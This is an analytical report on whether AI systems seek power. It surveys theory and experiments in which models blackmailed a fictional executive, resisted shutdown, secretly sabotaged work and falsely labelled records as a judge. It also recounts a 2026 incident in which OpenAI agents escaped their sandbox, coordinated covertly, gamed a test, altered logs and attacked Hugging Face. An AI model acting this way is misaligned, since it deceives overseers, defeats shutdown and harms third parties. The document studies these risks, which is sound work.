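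The same point applies to the machine that calculates pi. Suppose it also cares about people, and counts the harm of an attempted takeover as a loss equal to 2,000 units of digits. Even if it were certain to succeed, the result would be:

1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000

Cooperation is worth 100 to the machine, so it would never attack. This works even if the machine's values are imperfect, as long as they give people enough weight. If it counted the harm as only 500, an attack would be worthwhile once the chance of success passed 60%.

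Thorstad also objects to the way Turner and colleagues count outcomes. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large group of harmless states that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland contained ten end states and staying outside led to three, the best of the 13 would be in Dreamland with probability:

10 ÷ 13 ≈ 77%

The theorem would then imply that most agents would choose to spend eternity counting sheep. If that is right, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But a sensible agent might see ten kinds of sheep-counting as much the same, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what agents would do.

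This is a serious problem for any prediction that relies on counting, but a smaller one for Omohundro's original example. The chess robot would stay out of Dreamland no matter how many states Dreamland had, because none of them contained a chessboard. If we know that a system has an unfinished task and cares about little else, we can see why it might resist shutdown without counting outcomes.

Thorstad also argues that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the values it will actually have. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the fact that someone could write down the opposite preferences doesn't mean he came close to having them. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of bad preferences he might have had, but it wouldn't make him more dangerous. The same may be true of an AI system that learns its values from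 reasonably good training.

But training does go wrong. In one experiment Thorstad discusses, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in a place with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks such mistakes are far too small to support a prediction of catastrophe, and that language models understand instructions much better than simple agents do. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

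That is good evidence that the model understood the problem with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do. People who can explain why lying is wrong sometimes lie. A better test gives an agent a goal, the means to break a rule and some reason to break it, as researchers have done in experiments on shutdown and blackmail.

### Whether AI systems will pursue goals so single-mindedly

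In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questions whether AI systems will have the kind of goals the argument requires. A thermostat reliably brings a room to 68 degrees. A system that maximized the chance of 68 degrees might upgrade the house, fund research and build a mining empire to pay for it. She thinks many useful systems could fall between these extremes. She calls them "weak pseudo-agents", which tend to bring about a result but don't look for every possible way to achieve it.

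She imagines a house-tidying machine made of an enormous number of rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy very well without ever finding a strange new way to get a tidy house or a reason to rewrite its own rules.

Grace also doubts that a system would steadily become more consistent, as Omohundro expected. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. Now it prefers bananas to oranges, but its preferences are still circular. She thinks failed repairs like this are probably less common than successful ones, but she isn't sure.

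Grace argues that economic incentives don't clearly favour single-minded systems either. An agent that can plan for itself saves its user work, but employers often prefer someone who follows the rules to someone who advances the company's interests in unexpected ways. If a system's extreme pursuit of a goal causes expensive trouble, customers will have a reason to buy a milder one. But she notes that this incentive is weaker when other people suffer the harm.

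Her essay appeared a few months before ChatGPT. She suggested that if her objection was right, most demand might be for systems that simply turn an input into an output, as GPT and the image generator DALL-E did. That suggestion has held up poorly, because companies have since put enormous effort into agents, which they train on the results of long tasks. She also described AI that behaves like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, who makes plans and forecasts but doesn't try to take over the world. That description fits today's systems better, and the office agent that switched to another room when it lost the first one is a small example.

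But training on results can weaken the limits that would keep an agent like that. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes broke the rules of METR's tasks in order to pass them. This shows that a system can put success ahead of its instructions without being a perfect maximizer, though cheating on a test is very far from seeking power.

### Aims learned from human writing

Early theorists expected the first very capable machines to have alien minds. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, argue that language models have turned out differently because they learned from human text. The models' goals in conversation seem roughly human, and they have become excellent at reasoning without any sign of having a single goal to maximize. If so, treating a model's goals as a random draw from all the goals a mind could have is misleading.

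Grace makes a similar argument using pictures of faces. A child who draws a face from memory might leave out the nose, but a network trained on photographs almost never does. Someone who wrote down a list of human values might forget boredom, and a machine that followed the list might repeat one perfect moment forever. A system that learned from a vast number of examples would be less likely to make such a mistake. She adds that people's values also differ from one another, so a small difference between an AI system's values and ours need not be a disaster. Her main reservation is that training might produce a system that understood its situation and only pretended to share our values. Its real values could then be almost anything.

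Salib and Goldstein give two reasons for continued concern. Training on results may pull models' aims away from human ones, and the argument that imitators are safe also fails for models trained this way. Human aims can also be dangerous, since people compete for scarce resources and sometimes go to war over them. To give AI systems a reason to cooperate, Salib and Goldstein would let sufficiently capable ones own property, make contracts and bring some kinds of lawsuit. Under this proposal, AI systems would legally hold some of the resources that Bostrom feared they would seize.

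Salib has also argued that an AI system might avoid building a more powerful successor because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals. Human developers can't be sure that AI will share their goals either, and many have built it anyway.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has a much darker view of what training does. A reader who struggled to see why language models were an existential risk asked him how training with human feedback could fail so badly that everyone on Earth died. Yudkowsky told him to imagine capturing a species of extremely intelligent aliens who think 1,000 times faster than people, locking their whole civilisation in a box, and bombing it whenever its output doesn't match a target. He then asked what the aliens could do if someone connected them directly to the internet after this training.

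The answer explains why good behaviour in training might be misleading. The aliens would learn to produce the right output but still want to escape, and their captors could see only the output. But applied to a language model, the answer assumes most of what the reader was asking about. The aliens have lives, goals and a grievance before their training begins. A language model starts as a network of random numbers, and training changes those numbers directly instead of threatening something that already exists. One critic of the exchange wrote that the process has no resemblance to dropping bombs. Yudkowsky could reply that a model might develop its own aims during training and learn to hide them. This is possible, and Grace allows for the same danger, but the story of the aliens gives no reason to think it has happened in any particular model.

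Instrumental convergence is best understood as a conditional claim. A system has a reason to resist shutdown if it pursues a goal that lasts beyond the present moment, can foresee the shutdown, has some way to prevent it, and doesn't care enough about obeying people to accept it. To go on to disempower humanity, it would also need a goal that total power would serve much better than cooperation, a good chance of success, and little concern for the people in its way. The chess robot Omohundro describes would meet the conditions for resisting shutdown. We can't determine from the theory whether Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra does, because that depends on what training has put into its weights.

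## Experiments in which models resisted shutdown or used blackmail

Researchers can create some of the conditions under which a machine would have a reason to resist shutdown. They give a model a task, let it learn that someone is about to switch it off, leave it a way to interfere, and record what it does. Two such experiments drew wide attention in 2025. In Anthropic's experiment, models blackmailed a fictional executive. In one by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, models blocked a shutdown and went on solving maths problems. Few people dispute that this happened, but people disagree about why. The question is harder to answer with newer models because they often recognise such tests.

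### The executive's affair

Anthropic published its study, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. The company tested 16 models in simulated workplaces, where they had access to sensitive information and could act without asking a human (FOX 29, *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*). The models had harmless goals, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness.

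In the best-known scenario, the model could read a fictional company's email. From the messages, it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair (Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). Nobody instructed the models to use the affair, but many used it to blackmail the supervisor. heise online's *Study* quotes a message in which a model threatened to send details to the board of directors unless the supervisor cancelled the deletion.

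Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, some models let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

Anthropic measured how often a model sent a threat. It inferred that an AI agent might behave like a disloyal employee who puts a goal ahead of ethics and the employer's wishes. In the scenario, the shutdown threatened both the model and its assigned goal, so the model could have been acting to protect either one. Anthropic therefore also ran versions without an explicit conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. The Decoder reports that models sometimes took harmful actions in those versions too.

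That result suggests that the assigned goal wasn't the only cause. It doesn't show that the models wanted to survive, because the emails still described a threatened machine and a compromising secret, and the fiction used to train models contains many such stories. Anthropic later favoured a similar explanation, and heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company as blaming "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving".

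Anthropic had considered two explanations for the blackmail. The rewards used in later training might have accidentally encouraged it, or the tendency might have come from the first stage of training and never been corrected. *Teaching Claude why* reports that the company now thinks the second explanation is mostly right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which did not prepare the model to behave well as an agent.

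### A maths test with an off switch

Palisade's experiment used a much simpler scenario. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems, and the model had to run a small program to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would trigger a script that shut the model down. The team counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

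Nobody had told the models that shutdown mattered more than their task, so Schlatter's team added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the team told Grok 4 to accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task, the rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% only when they told the model that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". The team concluded that resistance may be hard to eliminate in some leading systems and situations.

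An off switch that fails one time in 50 is unreliable. But the companies that ran these models could also have cut them off from outside, without relying on the script in the test.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes five versions, each with 1,000 attempts:

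| Version of the test | Attempts in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| The instructions don't mention shutdown | 7% |
| The instructions say to comply with a shutdown message | 84% |
| The instructions say that shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has finished its task | 100% |

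The 7% figure overstates how often models resisted, because the team counted any response other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure. A model that tried to save its answers first therefore counted as a failure too. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful resistance.

The last two rows of the table are the most informative. Gemini did not resist more when the message said it would be wiped, and it did not resist once its work was done. A model with a strong wish to survive should have done both. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 attempts each. The team also tried Palisade's own clarified wording, which worked less well than the team's. This helps explain why Palisade had found resistance harder to remove.

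A perfect score in 1,000 attempts doesn't establish a rate of zero. If the model resisted in 0.3% of cases, the chance of seeing no resistance at all would be:

0.997^1,000 ≈ 5%

The result therefore rules out a rate much above 0.3%, at least for this wording and this task. A company that shut down a million agents a year could still see up to 3,000 of them resist. The DeepMind team said that resistance might well return in a modified version of the test.

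### Following orders or following a goal

DeepMind's team concluded that the models had been unsure which instruction mattered more. The team saw the original result as a warning about accidents, in which an agent does harm that neither it nor its user intended, rather than as strong evidence that models pursue their own agenda.

A commenter on the post objected that this missed the point. He argued that models recognise that staying on is useful for many goals, but current ones give priority to explicit instructions. Developers can tell models not to engage in each kind of bad behaviour they have thought of, but he doubted that this would work for long, because so many kinds of bad behaviour are useful.

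One of the investigators replied that a model might block a shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task, or because training had given the model a general tendency to preserve itself. He thought the first reason was enough to explain every result, and he no longer counted the experiment as evidence for the second. The commenter answered that the first reason was what worried him, because a system that reasons this way about a maths test needs only to think harder to see that the same reasoning applies to many other tasks.

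The commenter is right about the theory, because a model that blocks a shutdown script to finish its math problems is a small, real example of what Omohundro expected of his chess robot. But the investigator is right that little follows from this. The models stopped resisting when the task was over or the instructions were clear, so whatever made them resist was short-lived and easy to outweigh.

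Ambiguous instructions also can't explain every case. In the second version of DeepMind's test, the instructions plainly told Gemini to comply, but in 16% of attempts it did something else first. A person who had agreed to comply would not normally argue that the task came first.

Thorstad also argues that finishing a maths test harms nobody, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a model would resist shutdown when continuing would cause a catastrophe. He adds that it was a single study of a single task, and that after the added instruction most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other 12 models might even be evidence against widespread resistance. That seems too generous, because GPT-5 and o3 resisted nearly as often as Grok 4 until someone told them not to, and many people who use agents will never think to write such an instruction.

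### Apes, actors and desserts

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this whole field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The 12 researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, which runs such tests itself. They don't dismiss the possibility that AI systems might scheme or threaten humanity, and say they want better experiments because the risk is serious.

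The ape researchers had some striking stories, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But nobody had worked out how often apes would produce a sensible pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the chimp. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repetitive request for an orange.

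Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in the story of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA, which Baum also discussed. A researcher suggested the website where the model found its human helper, and a researcher had to browse for it. This criticism applies less to the blackmail and shutdown studies, which reported how often the behaviour occurred.

Their complaint about missing comparisons applies to both. A model told to solve problems and also to shut down has conflicting instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless subject. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert but also that another is better. The experiment would have the same structure, but nobody would call it a threat to humanity if the model wavered between the two. DeepMind took a step in this direction by running versions without a conflict.

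The dessert test would help identify the cause of the behaviour, but the behaviour could still be harmful. A model that recommends the wrong cake because it handles conflicting orders badly may disable a safety control in another job for the same reason.

The blackmail scenario has a different weakness. Its designers closed off other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as Summerfield and colleagues point out and Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material. The 96% rate was therefore measured in a situation built to produce blackmail, and we can't use it to estimate how often an AI agent doing ordinary office work would blackmail anyone.

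They also compare a model to an actor. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly may threaten people on stage every night, but we don't conclude that he is violent. A model can play many characters, so a threat made in one role may be weak evidence of how it behaves in others.

Comparing a model to an actor helps predict when it will misbehave. If blackmail comes from playing a part, it should appear mainly in situations that resemble stories in which machines turn on people. Unlike an actor on stage, however, an agent with a real email account can send a real threat, and the person who receives it is no safer because the model was only playing a role.

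### Threats that begin with someone else's words

*Can LLMs Threaten Human Survival?* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, November 2025) goes much further into role-play. It uses a feature called prefix completion, in which the user writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it. The 2,138 openings, half in Chinese and half in English, put an AI assistant in conflict with humans, for example because it wants revenge or is trying to seize power. The team wrote 70 of them by hand, ending them with phrases such as "My actions are as follows:". A model playing a novelist wrote most of the others.

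The team scored each continuation from 0 to 100% for hostility and for how much real danger its proposed actions would pose. On the English openings, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 66% for hostility and 40% for danger, even though its general instructions were to be a faithful assistant. On a standard collection of harmful requests, the same model scored 8% for hostility and 6% for danger. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 22% and 5% on the English openings.

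These scores mostly measure how well a model continues a text, as GPT-2 did with its story about Mrs. Taylor. If an answer begins with a machine swearing revenge, the most likely next sentence is more about revenge. Cui and colleagues themselves explain that generating text one word at a time favours coherence, which weakens the effect of safety training.

In the blackmail experiment, researchers gave the model a harmless goal and some emails. The model had to identify the affair as useful, connect it with the shutdown, write the threat and send it. The scenario pushed it towards blackmail, but the model produced the hostile plan itself. In Cui and colleagues' test, the people who wrote the opening supplied the hostile aim, so a threatening answer is not evidence that the model has such an aim.

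The team also offered models equal numbers of tools described as protecting humans and tools described as destroying them. When the opening supplied for a model's answer was hostile, the model often chose the destructive tools. Choosing a tool is closer to action, but the choice still follows from the supplied text. The finding is more useful as a warning about misuse and security, since someone who controls the opening of an agent's answers may be able to turn it against its users. Anyone who connects an agent to dangerous equipment should assume that this could happen.

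### What newer models do

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had a perfect score on its tests for the original blackmail behavior, meaning that none of them blackmailed anyone.

Anthropic's training experiments show that models can score well on these tests for different reasons. The company first trained a model on examples closely resembling the tests, in which an AI declines an opportunity to misbehave. Across three tests, the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to 3% when the examples also included the AI's reasons for behaving well. Anthropic got the same improvement with a very different set of examples, in which users with an ethical dilemma asked the model for advice. That set was 28 times smaller, and the model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment.

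A model can also learn to pass a test without behaving much better in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios like those in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations very different from its training.

Researchers still find new failures when they look for them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up the blackmail study with models from six developers. In one scenario, an AI agent at a fictional laboratory has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, and the project leader has overruled the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly in one run, and the other ten models never did in a combined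 200 runs. But several of those ten interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs.

With only 20 runs, the true rate of secret sabotage for Gemini in this scenario could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. Lynch and colleagues warn against using such figures to rank models, because they deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They defend the method by arguing that a concrete failure gives developers something to measure and fix before agents get more authority. That is a good reason to run such tests, but we can infer little about ordinary use from rates obtained this way.

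Another of their experiments has the kind of comparison Summerfield and colleagues wanted. A model acting as a judge read a record of another model refusing an order, for example to help with mass surveillance, and had to label the refusal as non-compliance. In one version, the instructions said that records with this label would help train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label, "compliant", in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the instructions said instead that records labelled "compliant" would be used this way, the rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

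The records and correct answers were the same each time, so the stated consequence must have caused most of the difference. The judge gave a false answer to protect a value in future models, which resembles the goal preservation that Bostrom predicted. The value was decent, which makes the result less alarming in one way. It is still a problem for developers who use models to check other models, because a judge that lies for good reasons may also lie for mistaken ones.

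A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's false labels to 6.7%, though the model then often refused to give any label. Models from other developers gave far fewer false labels even before this change, but the researchers had chosen records about issues that Claude models tend to care about.

Models have also protected one another. In tests by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had a good history, according to Fortune (2026). The article contrasts this with a Google DeepMind finding that sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, said her team's prompts did not do this. If so, confusion about an assigned task is a less likely explanation here, but imitation remains a likely one. The team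 suggested that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, according to a second Fortune article (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for sabotage in scenarios where a model works as a research assistant at a leading AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which the institute later applied to newer models. Some of the tests measure whether a model continues sabotage that is already under way. AISI found that Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

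Google reported in October 2026 that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. This is an encouraging change from Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour, but the two models faced different tests, so we can't use the results to measure how much the newer one has improved. Dragan and Popa (2026) add in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, in rare cases during training, Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading.

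### When a model suspects a test

A low rate of bad behaviour is reassuring only if the model would act the same way when it thought the situation was real. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the first model on Anthropic's list of perfect scores. But according to a passage from its system card, or safety report, quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, Anthropic withheld the full blackmail results because the model had often said that it was in a test. The company added that it did not trust the results "to be representative of behavior in the real extreme situations".

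A simple calculation shows how misleading such a score could be. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Let s be the share of test runs in which it does so, and r the rate at which it would blackmail someone if it thought the situation was real:

observed rate = (1 − s) × r

Suppose a model recognizes 95% of its test runs as tests and never blackmails anyone in those runs, but does so in 20% of the runs it believes are real. The observed blackmail rate would be 1%, and the chance of seeing no blackmail in 100 runs would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. A developer could therefore report a perfect score for a model that would blackmail someone in one real case out of five. Nobody knows either rate for any current model, and the rate of blackmail in situations a model believes are real might be zero.

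The original study offers some evidence for this worry. The Decoder reports that models in the study misbehaved more often when they believed they were not being tested. In other experiments, though, suspecting a test may make models behave worse. DeepMind's team examined the attempts in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply despite a clear warning. In 89% of them, the model had considered whether getting around the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A model that treats a test as a puzzle may therefore resist shutdown there but accept it in real use.

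Lynch and colleagues' results point in neither direction very clearly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that most often sabotaged the experiment in secret, was also the one that most often mentioned a possible test, in 12 of 20 runs. It sabotaged the work secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8:

7 ÷ 12 ≈ 58%

4 ÷ 8 = 50%

One more or one fewer secret act in the smaller group would change its rate by more than the difference between the two groups' rates. The comparison also depends on what the model wrote, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

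Google's work on Gemini 4 Argon is a reason to take that possibility seriously. In a small training run that did not contribute to any released model, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less common, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Training had mainly changed what the model wrote about its shortcuts, and it could presumably do the same to what a model writes about tests.

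More realistic scenarios would help, but a fully realistic test of blackmail or escape would put real people at risk. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that its audits could not yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. It also judged that models were not yet capable enough for a failure like blackmail to pose a catastrophic risk.

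## When OpenAI's agents reached the internet in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI accidentally came close to running a fully realistic test of whether agents would break out and do harm. Agents it meant to keep apart found one another, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A forum post, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, argues that instrumental convergence "doesn't seem theoretical anymore" and that swarms of agents could soon establish themselves independently on the internet. Whether the post is right depends on why the agents acted as they did and what they would need to keep running without OpenAI.

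### Message boards that nobody approved

The agents' earliest public traces are on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers. According to Willison, agents began posting lists of links there on May 24, and a moderator removed them on June 2. Two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so the agents made backup copies with names that began with ZZZ. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, including messages that shared test answers or ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

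Accounts differ on what these agents were supposed to be doing. Ars Technica wrote that OpenAI was probably testing their hacking ability. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* says they had timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web. The name of one of the backup pages referred to construction wages, which fits the second account better.

Reuters reports that outside researchers found the wiki activity in late August while searching the internet for stray agents. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already known about it for weeks without telling the public. The company says the activity was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers agree that different agents were responsible.

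However, the same behaviour had appeared inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, from May 12, agents in training left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. One model in training at the time, an internal research model, later drove the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI team saw some of the messages in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage in early July didn't realise how important the messages were. They rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the messages, and testing resumed.

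### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 7 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to get hidden text, the flag. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. The instructions allowed only the intended flaw, but the agents got out by exploiting previously unknown weaknesses in the shared software store. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the internal model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

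Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Per task, that is:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Unsolved tasks were therefore about 47 times as likely as other tasks to come up in discussion. Agents could stop once they finished a task, so those with an impossible one kept looking for another way to do it.

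On July 8 an agent stuck on one of these tasks posted a request for help where other agents could see it. More than 50 agents joined the new message board within a few hours, and about 1,200 had joined by July 13. They quickly worked out how to calculate any flag they wanted, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected a second check on how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to fool this second check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

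The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this imaginary marker. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, and over 90% of them took part.

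*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) summarises the harm that Hugging Face reported. The company recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions. The agents had reached five customer datasets that seemed to contain test material, along with internal credentials, a database and some source code. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in any software it shipped. The agents also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says this did not affect its customers' data.

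Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the attack, told the police and published a warning on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI says it found the agents on July 19 through one of its own security alerts and linked them to the attack on Hugging Face the next day.

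Much of this rests on OpenAI's own account. The main independent check comes from Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the safety research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI without pay and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and had the right to remove confidential information. The three could not read that much text themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but could not rule it out. Their counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than their account of the agents' reasons.

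### Two pauses

On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Astra had no part in the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two weeks ended.

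A second incident tested the new safeguards on September 20. A research model was answering a question in a training task, using a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model reached the live internet and a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said the pause would last until it had confirmed a fix and done more security testing.

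Nobody has reported serious harm from the September incident, but it was one of many. TechSpot also describes an agent that got around restrictions on an Australian government site for health statistics in June. The authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw individual patients' records. In the United States, agents used keys they had found online to collect data from the Census Bureau. The research group Transluce also reported an attempt to break into an Education Department website, but OpenAI has not confirmed the attempt. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers keep finding more affected sites.

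Anthropic's models also broke into three organisations during tests. Axios points out that the models didn't escape, because someone had given them internet access by mistake. That makes the case less impressive as hacking, but an agent that attacks strangers because it can reach them is still doing something its developer didn't want.

### Cheating on a test, or seeking power

The agents on the message board collected things that would help with many goals. OpenAI says some stopped thinking about their own tasks and went after credentials and access that might help the group. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined the attack. It labelled 97 as interested in the marking program, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 66 as interested more broadly in shared computers or credentials. This looks much like Bostrom's prediction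 that agents will acquire resources.

But the thesis is about systems with very different final goals, and these agents had nearly the same one. They were attacking different programs, but all were trying to get a pass from what they took to be the same grader, so it isn't surprising that they looked for the same information. The German wiki is better evidence, because agents that seem to have had an unrelated task also built a message board there, and made backups to protect it when someone began deleting it.

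Even the unauthorised communication between agents could be a habit learned in training. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and it believes this training led agents to communicate even when they didn't have permission. Its monitoring showed that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. If OpenAI is right, the agents didn't have to work out for themselves that allies are useful.

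The prediction about survival was much less accurate. The board's research included experiments likely to crash the agent running them, and agents volunteered for these to produce information for the others. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". Another agent concluded that ending its run early was rational, even though it had a very large budget left. Bostrom did allow that a program with many copies might have little reason to protect any one of them. But the volunteers were also giving up their own tasks, so pursuing an assigned goal can't be the whole explanation. Most seem to have given up little, because they thought they had already spoiled their chance of passing.

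The agents also took orders from one another. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised this might do real harm. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as if it now had permission. A few agents refused to take part. One asked the others whether to email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and no agent sent the email. Wijk and colleagues found that these concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

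The agents aimed most of their deception at the imaginary marker. At least 20% of them showed an interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of an effort to hide from people, which is mildly reassuring about the agents' motives. But a search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that even considered alerting a human, and none did.

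OpenAI has described a simpler case that didn't involve a swarm. Researchers asked a model to improve a public benchmark and to post its results only on the company's Slack. The benchmark came with instructions for entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions so it could post them there. Earlier models had tried to do the same but gave up, so the later model was more dangerous because it was more persistent and skilled, not because it had a new goal.

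The best explanation of the Hugging Face attack is that agents pursued a test score by forbidden means, and the attack grew much larger because they helped and obeyed one another. The forum post's claim that such models build "more power for themselves" goes too far, since many of these agents gave up their own runs for the group. But the agents did meet the conditions of Omohundro's argument, which are a harmless goal, an obstacle, and too little concern for the rules. The argument doesn't require a machine to want power for its own sake.

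### What OpenAI changed

Before July, OpenAI used software to read the models' reasoning in many of its training runs, but it didn't monitor the tests that led to the attack. It now monitors all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power this work uses. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

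OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This probably overstates how well the monitors work, because the company improved them using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. A reduction of that size would cut 700 attackers to about seven, though a single agent was enough to start the message board.

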